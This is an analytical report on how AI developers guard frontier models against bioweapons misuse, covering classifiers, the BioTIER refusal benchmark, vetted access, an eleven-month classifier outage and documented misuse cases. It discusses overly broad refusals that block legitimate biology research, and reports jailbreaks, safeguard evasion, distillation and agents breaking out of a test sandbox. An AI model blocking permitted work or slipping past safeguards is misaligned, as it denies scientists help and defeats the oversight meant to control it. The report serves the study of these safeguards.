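OpenAI uses both approaches. When its automated tests don't provide enough evidence, it adds what it calls "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and expert red teaming. These also help show whether the automated tests measure the right things.

Quick tests on every model are better than slow studies at catching a sudden jump in capability, including one caused by an apparently minor update, as long as models are not already getting the top score. Slow studies add evidence about whether people can use a model's advice, and can show where they get stuck.

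A slow study, however, covers only the models available at the time. Suppose a company releases a new model every two months, and a trial takes eight months from start to publication, roughly as long as the one by Hong and colleagues. Four newer models will be out before the result is published. If the second of them has a dangerous new ability, the trial will not detect it. thezvi thinks the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach is a sudden change like this that the developer fails to anticipate.

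A developer could shorten the delay by booking the laboratory, recruiting participants and agreeing on the scoring before a new model is ready. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI planned to forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safeguards. It could use the same forecasts to decide when to start a trial. If a forecast is wrong, though, the company could spend millions of dollars testing a model that is little better than the last.

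Quick tests and slow studies are more useful together if developers run the same quick tests on the models in a study and on every later model. If a new model scores about the same, and the tests leave room for higher scores, the study is probably still a reasonable guide. If the new model scores much higher, the developer should treat the study as out of date and keep the stronger safeguards until it has new evidence.

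## How does the risk change what is released, and to whom?

Developers have mostly responded to weapons risk by adding safeguards to models before releasing them. In 2025, those safeguards covered a narrow set of questions about weapons. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was blocking almost all biology questions on its strongest public model, which made the burden on ordinary scientists much more obvious.

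### The main releases of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, partly so that its staff could test and refine them before a model clearly required them. When it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had acknowledged that such a model might come soon. It also kept the option of relaxing the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

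Anthropic designed these first protections to stop the model from guiding somebody through many connected stages of a CBRN weapons project. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with its precautionary High rating for ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse websites and operate a computer for its user. According to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to biology questions, OpenAI released the agent with extra safeguards and still applied the High rating to GPT-5.5 in 2026. The study also reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for CBRN but not its Critical Capability Level, and that Google released the model with precautionary protections.

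In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and critical software. The company at first considered the model too dangerous for the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It was mainly worried about the model's hacking ability, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

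Two months later, Anthropic released a successor under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the small group that already had access to Mythos Preview. If a user asked Fable 5 about most topics in biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely and soon, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

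Fable 5's biology blocks went further than Anthropic's policy required, because the model had crossed only the CB-1 threshold and the policy calls for wider protections only at CB-2. Anthropic widened the protections early because it was worried about well-resourced groups and because models could now do more real scientific work. As a result, Fable 5 blocked legitimate research that the narrower wording of CB-2 might have allowed.

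In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had also crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. The company gave it safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, an updated version of Fable, so the broad biology blocks now applied beyond the Fable line. When Anthropic released another update in November, its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the same arrangement as in June, with Fable available to everyone and Mythos to organisations that apply and pass the company's checks.

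### Has weapons risk ever stopped a launch?

No developer appears to have publicly cancelled a launch because of CBRN risk, and the delays that come closest mostly had other causes. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over worries about control. In July 2025, it also postponed gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it planned to publish. Sam Altman said the company needed more time to run safety tests and review high-risk areas, which may well have included weapons, though he did not say so.

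Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release, again because of cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software weaknesses despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of their report and placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. The company could not check each user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter cybersecurity classifier.

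In this episode, the US government took a model out of use overnight through export controls, although Anthropic's framework gives it no such power. The government could presumably do the same if it learned of a serious gap in a model's biology safeguards.

Weapons risk has also delayed access to one subject instead of a whole model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology instead of holding Fable 5 back by weeks or months while it improved its classifiers. Programmers therefore got the model in June, but virologists and drug developers had to wait for an access programme, which Anthropic had promised for the following weeks. By September, the company said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had established one.

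### What the safeguards consist of

Developers combine several safeguards because any one of them can fail. Users keep finding prompts that get past a model's refusal training, so developers add classifiers as a second check.

No sharp boundary separates harmless questions from dangerous ones, so a developer has to choose where its classifier starts blocking. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the "safety margin". The margin provides some protection against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that works only slightly beyond the blocking point will usually get answers to requests within the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous.

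In Fable 5, a blocked question goes to a weaker model, which by August 2026 was Claude Opus 5 for biology. The user still gets an answer, but this is only safe if the weaker model cannot give the same dangerous help. Each time Anthropic switches to a stronger fallback model, as it did from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, it has to judge again whether the fallback is safe.

A classifier can also miss an attack spread over many requests, which account monitoring is meant to catch. From June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for all use of its Mythos-class models, including by businesses, so that it could look for such attacks. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train new models on it.

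A company with confidential research may not want another company to store its questions, even for a month. In September, Anthropic announced a system that would keep the data in storage that the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without having their data retained. The exemption protects their privacy, but leaves Anthropic with less evidence to investigate if an attacker gains access to one of those accounts.

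Classifiers and monitoring cannot stop someone who has stolen the weights from misusing the model. Anthropic's ASL-3 security included more than 100 controls in May 2025, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If, hypothetically, the weights took up one terabyte and the outgoing connection carried at most 10 megabits a second, copying them would take more than nine days, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic described its data transfer limits at the time as preliminary. It designed the ASL-3 protections to withstand sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, and a state intelligence service might still be able to steal the weights.

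### Why an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless questions

Dangerous queries are rare, so even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless queries than dangerous ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that users send a model 10 million queries, of which 10 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the dangerous queries and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would stop nine or ten dangerous queries and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked query in a thousand would be dangerous.

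A filter ten times more precise would still wrongly block about 1,000 queries, or about a hundred harmless queries for every dangerous one it blocked. A block is therefore very weak evidence that a user means harm, and a company that closed accounts after a single block would almost always be punishing an innocent person.

Developers can reduce the errors by checking twice. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and a slower model to judge whether the content was dangerous. In the invented example, suppose a slower check looks at the 10,000 or so blocked queries, again catches 95 per cent of the dangerous ones, and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the harmless ones. About 1,000 wrong blocks remain, and the system still stops about nine of the ten dangerous queries. The second check uses more computing, delays the response and can miss dangerous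 queries that the first one caught.

The average also doesn't show who is wrongly blocked. Ten thousand wrong blocks among 10 million queries would hardly bother the general public if they were spread widely, but if they all fell on 100 virologists, each would be blocked an average of 100 times.

The 95 per cent figure is also misleading because a method that fools a classifier once may work repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who needed ten answers for a project would have almost no chance of getting all ten past the filter. Because a successful method can be reused, Anthropic focused its 2025 protections on universal jailbreaks, which reliably defeat the safeguards across a whole subject, and accepted that some single answers would get through.

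### The dispute over Fable 5's biology blocks

Medical research and weapons work overlap. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic argues that skilled attackers can use this overlap to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. The company chose to block far more than necessary because wrongly blocking a question usually wastes somebody's time, while answering a dangerous one could contribute to a catastrophe.

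The launch quickly led to a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task. Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That average covered all its users and every blocked subject, so biologists would have met fallbacks far more often than people in unrelated work such as web design.

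In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier learns from, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, the new classifier sent about 85 per cent fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. Users could get more answers about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

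Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85 per cent figure is therefore good news for patients and students, but probably a poor guide to what changed for scientists. The November update, Fable 5.2, blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, but still blocked most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

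Anthropic's own results give some idea of what those scientists were missing. Its protein designers said that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, and 9 of the 14 proteins they studied yielded strong candidates. These are a company's claims about its own product, and they concern an early stage of drug development. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* adds that many obstacles to faster drug development are in policy and operations, so blocking the model would delay new medicines by far less than a factor of ten. But Anthropic sets the rules on access, and its scientists could use the model for drug design while most outside researchers could not, which is an uncomfortable advantage.

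Launching with broad blocks is easier to defend than keeping them. If Anthropic would otherwise have released Fable 5 to nobody, blocking biology took nothing from biologists that they would have had. That defence weakens each month, because the company has more time to improve the classifier and vet researchers. Anthropic did loosen the blocks within about two months. Outsiders would need to know how many of the requests it still blocks come from working scientists to judge how much the blocks still hinder their work.

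### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A developer can easily reduce wrong refusals by refusing less of everything, so a fair test has to measure how often a model refuses both dangerous and harmless questions. SecureBio, one of the organisations that developers use for biological testing, built a benchmark called BioTIER to do this. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 questions, which fall into three tiers.

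| Tier | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Topics with the highest risk of catastrophe | 249 | Nobody, apart from vetted researchers who test safeguards |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified scientists |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. The refusal score is the share of dangerous and dual-use questions that a model declines to answer, and the permission score is the share of harmless questions that it answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal score, 96.4 per cent, but the lowest permission score, 76.3 per cent. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6 per cent of the dangerous and dual-use questions.

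Most of the 52 models answered every question on one of the highest-risk topics, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. That topic accounted for more than 40 per cent of the wrong answers from each of the four models with the best refusal scores. An overall score would not have shown this, so developers also need results for each topic.

Refusals also change after a model's launch. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July 2026, weeks after the first run, and found large shifts in three of them. SecureBio now runs the benchmark regularly and reports the later changes in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

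| Model | Period in 2026 | Dangerous and dual-use questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Little change |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Little change |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Little change |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Little change |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November | 88.5% to about 80% | Slight rise |
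| Claude Opus 5.5 | October to November | Stayed near 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |

The change in Gemini probably came from a new or stricter filter around the model. In the first run, the model itself produced all the refusals, but in July nearly all of them came from a block separate from the model. A system card describes safeguards at or just before launch, so the launch documents for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were soon out of date.

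In October, Opus 5.5 scored well below every model in the original study on harmless questions. SecureBio deliberately included harmless questions about subjects such as virology and bioweapons, and Marshall and colleagues found that the most cautious Claude models' wrong refusals were concentrated in those subjects. The score therefore does not mean that Opus 5.5 refused nearly two-thirds of ordinary biology questions. However, people who teach or write about subjects such as virology and bioweapons still need answers.

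The rise to 56.7 per cent in about a week, with almost no change in refusals of dangerous questions, suggests that Anthropic had been blocking more than it needed to. But the benchmark uses only single, direct questions, with no attempts to get past the safeguards. A smaller safety margin might help a determined attacker a lot while barely changing the benchmark results. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2, which also blocks less than its predecessor, are as robust as before, but a benchmark of direct questions cannot confirm that.

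BioTIER measures whether a model answers a question but doesn't assess whether the answer is correct or useful. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without ASL-3 protections, refused only 28.1 per cent of the dangerous and dual-use questions. That refusal rate may be acceptable if the model is too weak to give much real help, but alarming if the model is capable of giving it. Several AI companies helped fund the benchmark's development, although Marshall and colleagues say no funder had a role in writing the questions or analysing the results.

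### Access for vetted scientists

Trusted access could reduce the conflict between safety and research, because it lets the developer consider who is asking as well as what they ask. In June, Anthropic planned to offer a small number of biologists Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but with its cybersecurity safeguards. A vetted virologist would then get help with viruses but not with hacking. This approach sensibly lifts only the restrictions that would hinder a person's work.

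Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The programme, which Anthropic worked on with the US government, started slowly. When Anthropic announced that the first participants had enrolled, other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its Opus models. Anthropic expanded the programme shortly before releasing Mythos 5.2 in November.

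Marshall and colleagues recommend access of this kind for the middle tier of BioTIER, but warn that it is hard to run. Researchers may share login details, institutions supervise staff to different standards, and impostors may pose as scientists. A developer can also confirm someone's identity and employer without learning what they intend to do. A malicious user who passed vetting would probably have more scientific skill than an ordinary attacker, as well as a less restricted model. Account monitoring is therefore at least as important inside such a scheme as outside it.

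Vetting can also be unfair to honest people. A scientist at a large American university can easily prove where they work. This may be much harder for an independent researcher, or for one at a small institute in a country where Anthropic has few contacts, even if they work on a disease that no one at the university studies.

### Why publishing the weights is a different decision

Almost all these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. When a company publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and run it without classifiers or account monitoring. The model's training to refuse remains, but a user can remove it with further training. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, but a company can't take back a model once it has published the weights. Before release, it therefore has to consider how dangerous someone could make the model.

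OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it released in August 2025 after the delay. To imitate a well-equipped attacker, its researchers trained the larger model to comply with dangerous requests and to do as well as possible on biology tasks using web browsing. OpenAI reported that even this version did worse than o3, a model it had kept closed and rated below High. It also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models, and concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological ability already available but would not greatly advance it. The Safety Advisory Group found that the model had not reached High, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

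This is a much better test for an open-weight model than counting refusals. In BioTIER, gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1 per cent of the dangerous and dual-use questions, the highest rate of any open-weight model in the study. Those refusals may stop a casual user, but someone with the skill to retrain the model could remove most of them.

OpenAI's conclusion still depended on its judgement about o3, a model that had outscored most virologists on practical laboratory problems. If o3 was closer to the High threshold than the company believed, so was gpt-oss. The comparison with other open-weight models is also vulnerable to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

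People may find better ways to draw out an open-weight model's abilities years after its release, and the developer cannot add a filter to the copies already in use. The developer therefore needs a wider gap between the model's tested ability and the threshold than it would for a closed model.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few protections that remain after a model's weights are published. Marshall and colleagues recommend it for the highest-risk tier of BioTIER, and OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss. Users cannot switch filtering off as they could a classifier, but they may be able to supply the missing material themselves. Filtering is likely to hinder a novice, who doesn't know what is missing, more than an expert who already has the relevant papers.

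## Have the arrangements worked in practice?

Developers and outside testers focus mostly on whether someone can get past a safeguard that is running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its biology classifiers had not been running for a large group of users. A month later, it published five cases in which it had caught researchers using its models for worrying biological work. These two disclosures make up much of the public record of how the safeguards perform outside tests.

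### Eleven months without classifiers

AI developers pay outside workers to talk to their models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. Anthropic finds many of these workers through other companies and gives them access through what it calls human feedback platforms. In its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, the company disclosed that its biology classifiers had not worked on those platforms from May 2025, when it first released a model with the classifiers, until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

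The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious exchanges. Combining safeguards helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If a filter and a monitoring system each miss 5 per cent of dangerous requests and their failures are unrelated, one dangerous request in 400 gets past both, but all of them do if one setting turns off both systems.

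That left vetting by the outside companies as the main barrier. Anthropic found that many of these companies could not have stopped even "CB-1 threat actors", the people with basic technical backgrounds covered by its lower threshold. It thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them before April 2026, for example as a red teamer. Most of the workers could also hold open-ended conversations with the models, which is far more useful to an attacker than rating a fixed set of answers.

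Safety frameworks mostly cover use by the public and by a developer's own staff. The public gets a model with classifiers, while staff undergo background checks and have limited access. These contractors had a model without classifiers, and many had passed only weak checks. Developers promise in these frameworks to limit the misuse of released models, but a contractor platform does not count as a release, so a company could keep that promise fully and still leave this gap.

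### The search through old conversations

Anthropic still had the original conversations, so it used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to read everything people had typed during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | A random sample of 30 |
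| Everyone else | 62 | All |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations that might count as dual-use. Clubic's French news report *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the same figures.

This is fairly good evidence that contractors did not openly use the gap to work on a weapon, but weaker evidence about anyone who was trying to hide it. By Anthropic's account, a malicious person could have got in through a red-teaming job, where dangerous questions look like ordinary work. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, while they read all 62 of the others. If 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. Reading the remaining 348 would have added little work to a search of 133 million exchanges.

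The result also depends on how well Sonnet 5 flags dangerous conversations, because people saw only the ones it flagged. Anthropic could measure how many it misses by mixing known dangerous conversations into the old ones and counting how many of them it flags.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that long-running help is probably more dangerous, but argues that one conversation could be enough for someone stuck on one problem. That seems right for a skilled group, which may need only a single answer, but a novice would probably need help many times.

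### Why Anthropic corrected its February rating

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off. In August, it changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". It had already rated the risk from new weapons as low in February, so the correction presumably concerns known weapons, which these classifiers are mainly designed to block.

The company changed the old rating even though it had not discovered an attack. A risk rating reflects how well protected the models were at the time, and the February report had not considered the contractor platforms, where tens of thousands of people had access without the classifiers the report relied on.

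Anthropic also concluded more generally that there are now more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this should be the main concern. Finding one faulty safeguard is a good reason to check the others, even if no harm has resulted.

The size of the change is unclear because, as thezvi points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition. The August report does contain some numbers for new weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these estimates gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group.

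The overall estimates that Anthropic cites range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits if there are about ten such groups. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of accidental release. With a range this wide, the public can learn little from a one-word change in a rating except that the company is less confident than before.

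The same report also raised Anthropic's rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts harmfully of its own accord, from very low to low. Most press coverage led with that change. Only the weapons rating changed because of the classifiers.

### Contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Another failure involved the same platforms. In April 2026, somebody outside Anthropic told the company that a few contractors were using its models for things other than their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, which was closed to the public. The contractors had had access to Anthropic's models for several weeks, and to Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks, without classifiers to block biology questions.

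The Next Web reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took the model's weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's main networks. The quick response is a good sign, but the 90 minutes don't measure how long the company was exposed, because they exclude the time before the tip arrived. Without the tip, the access might have continued for much longer.

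Anthropic reviewed the logs and concluded that the risk was low. thezvi also doubts that the contractors were working on biological weapons, and would worry more about distillation, in which somebody trains another model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology even if the copied answers contain little about the subject, and the original model's safeguards don't carry over to it. In September, the company reported that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview.

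A restricted release depends on securing every route to the model, including those nobody considers part of the release. Anthropic chose its approved organisations carefully, but the contractors got in through a part of the company's systems that its February risk assessment had left out.

### Five cases of worrying research

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases involve researchers whose work could support the development of biological weapons.

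| Subject of the research | What the classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the original requests | Later, editing of research documents |
| Bird flu | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, in the company's view | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Did not block the work | A complete grant application in about an hour |
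| Animal venoms | Let most of the work through | Computational work with a stated medical aim |
| Other toxins | Let most of the work through | Computational design and progress reports |

The chikungunya case shows Anthropic's safeguards working in sequence. A classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and the application's subject and a link to a military research institute worried staff enough to investigate. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The company banned the accounts in May 2026 and told other AI developers and government authorities what it had found.

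The case also shows how little a ban can achieve. The people running the platform were using Claude again within days. They arranged for other companies' more permissive models to answer questions that Claude would refuse. The research continued, and Claude helped edit the results. For the scientists, Anthropic's refusal mostly meant getting answers from a different supplier. If the other models were about as good, the classifier kept Anthropic from contributing but did little to reduce the risk.

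In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 over several weeks. Anthropic thinks its classifiers forced the researcher to use these weaker models, and so limited the help the researcher could get. This is plausible, but the case would be weaker evidence that the classifiers worked if the researcher had chosen the models for another reason, such as price.

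The classifiers blocked little of the work in the other three cases, partly by design. Anthropic had built the classifiers on these models to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and the researchers were professionals doing other kinds of work. The orthopoxvirus application, for example, was about weakening a virus. Fable 5's much broader blocks would probably have stopped more of this work, along with a great deal of harmless research. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot solve the problem alone and that the company should offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to vetted users. The cases support that conclusion, though it matches the policy Anthropic had already adopted.

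Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using its models from places where it doesn't offer them, which also makes the detections look weaker. A researcher doing the same work in a permitted country would not have broken that rule, and the company might have had no clear grounds for a ban.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Their stronger safeguards may be part of the reason. But Fable was available to the public for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and anyone who wanted help with biology had good reason to choose a model that answered more questions.

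### What the company could not establish

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people meant harm. It describes them as working scientists, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. Their intent was not clear from the subject of their research alone, because research on how a virus becomes more dangerous can also help other scientists recognise a natural outbreak early.

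Scientists may not know that they are working on weapons. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. An investigator who read every message one of them sent might have found nothing incriminating.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. Some had notable dual-use potential, but the company describes most of them as ordinary civilian science. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes the 35 as efforts with potentially concerning activity, which makes the finding sound worse than it was. The figure also can't be used as a rate of misuse among Claude's users, because Anthropic searched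 only activity linked to these institutions.

Google had published its own example two days before Anthropic. According to Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons*, somebody tried to get Gemini to produce a full technical guide to making weaponised biological agents. Anthropic was therefore already out of date when it wrote that, to its knowledge, no company had yet published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

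The person in Google's case stated a dangerous aim, but such a request doesn't show whether the person had a laboratory or any training. The researchers in Anthropic's cases had the skills and, in some cases, apparently the facilities, but had not stated any wish to hurt anyone. Anthropic argues that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since more capable ones would hide their intent. If so, the people easiest to catch are usually the least dangerous, and a large number of blocked requests is weak evidence that a company would catch more capable people.

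Neither company has shown that a model brought anybody closer to a usable weapon. Anthropic had more evidence for conventional weapons. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software, test-fired a rocket and came back within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. The biological cases contain no comparable evidence of a model's effect on a weapon. They show that skilled people want this kind of help badly enough to get around a ban, but the size of the uplift is still a matter of judgement.

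### What a disclosure is worth

Anthropic publishes these failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps, and disclosure can have that effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a cybersecurity test, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own tests. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the review found incidents going back to April that had gone unnoticed for about three months. The letter criticises Anthropic for giving no sign that its own systems would ever have caught them.

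The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the Mythos Preview incident, which was discovered through an outside tip. In both cases, Anthropic investigated quickly after someone else gave it a reason to. Outsiders also seem good at finding weaknesses in the classifiers. Citing the August report, thezvi notes that the UK's AI Security Institute appears to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods.

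In August, The Next Web reported that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. This does not mean that the rivals' safeguards were better, because the public cannot tell from a developer's silence whether it searched for gaps. Suppose that half of all developers have a gap like Anthropic's, and that a developer that searches properly has an 80 per cent chance of finding it and always publishes what it finds. If that developer reports nothing, the chance that it has a gap falls from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent, whereas the chance stays at 50 per cent for a developer that reports nothing because it never searched.

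The incentives make this worse, because the company that looks for gaps and publishes them gets the bad headlines. Marking Anthropic down for the classifier gap while crediting the other companies as if they had none would reward companies for not looking for gaps.

A company that discloses some failures may still have withheld the worst ones. thezvi took the August report as modestly good news, but only on the assumption that Anthropic had not left out anything much more serious. Anthropic did withhold one incident completely. Claude Mythos 5, which the company had asked to review a draft of the section on misalignment, wrote that the incident was among the most informative about the models' behaviour and that the company could have published an abstracted version. The incident concerned alignment rather than weapons, but its omission shows that the company chooses what enters the public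 record.

### Why the outside ratings missed it

Ratings of safety frameworks also compare developers, but they mainly assess written promises. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the best governance score when its classifiers were off for thousands of contractors. The raters had not made a mistake, because Anthropic itself didn't know about the problem and no document mentioned it.

A high governance score may still be informative, because a company that has promised to report its failures regularly is easier to hold to account when it finds one. Anthropic's disclosure appeared in a report that its policy required it to publish. But Google scored far lower on governance and still published its September case, while G42, an Emirati technology company that came second, has no comparable disclosure in the public record described here.

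Reviewing a developer's risk report goes deeper than scoring its policy, but it might also have missed the classifier gap. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, working first from the text Anthropic had sent and then from the changes it expected Anthropic to make. A reviewer can find a weak argument this way, but to find the classifier gap, a reviewer of the weapons section would have had to ask about platforms the report never mentioned.

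Testing the safeguard itself would have been more direct. A developer can set its classifier to block a harmless test message, regularly send that message through every route to the model, including contractor platforms, and confirm that the system blocks and records it. A weekly check would probably have exposed the problem in May 2025. Outside assessors could ask for the results without learning anything sensitive about weapons.

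## Can a developer drop or weaken these arrangements?

A developer can change a safety policy that it wrote itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the Board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which does not have to agree. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not learn about a weaker rule until that day.

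### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly pledged not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

The promise always included an exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rival building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic promised in that case to press the US government to act. The new condition was much easier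 to meet, because one competitor with weak filters could be enough.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the pledge and separated the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep the risk low. Anthropic does not promise to adopt the second set if other developers don't.

For known chemical and biological weapons, the separation currently makes little difference, because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry. It doesn't say the same about new ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi infers that where the company doesn't say it expects to meet the industry standard, it probably doesn't expect to. In the update, Anthropic left all existing safeguards in place but weakened its promise about future models.

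### The argument for dropping it

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

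Anthropic also doubted that it could keep the old promise. When it announced the new version, it cited RAND's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

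Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave a company's staff a strong reason to find that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, even if it had, because crossing one would force the company to pause. This matters particularly for weapons, because the thresholds depend on judgement and the evidence is often ambiguous. Removing the required pause should make an honest finding easier, although it also means the finding has less effect.

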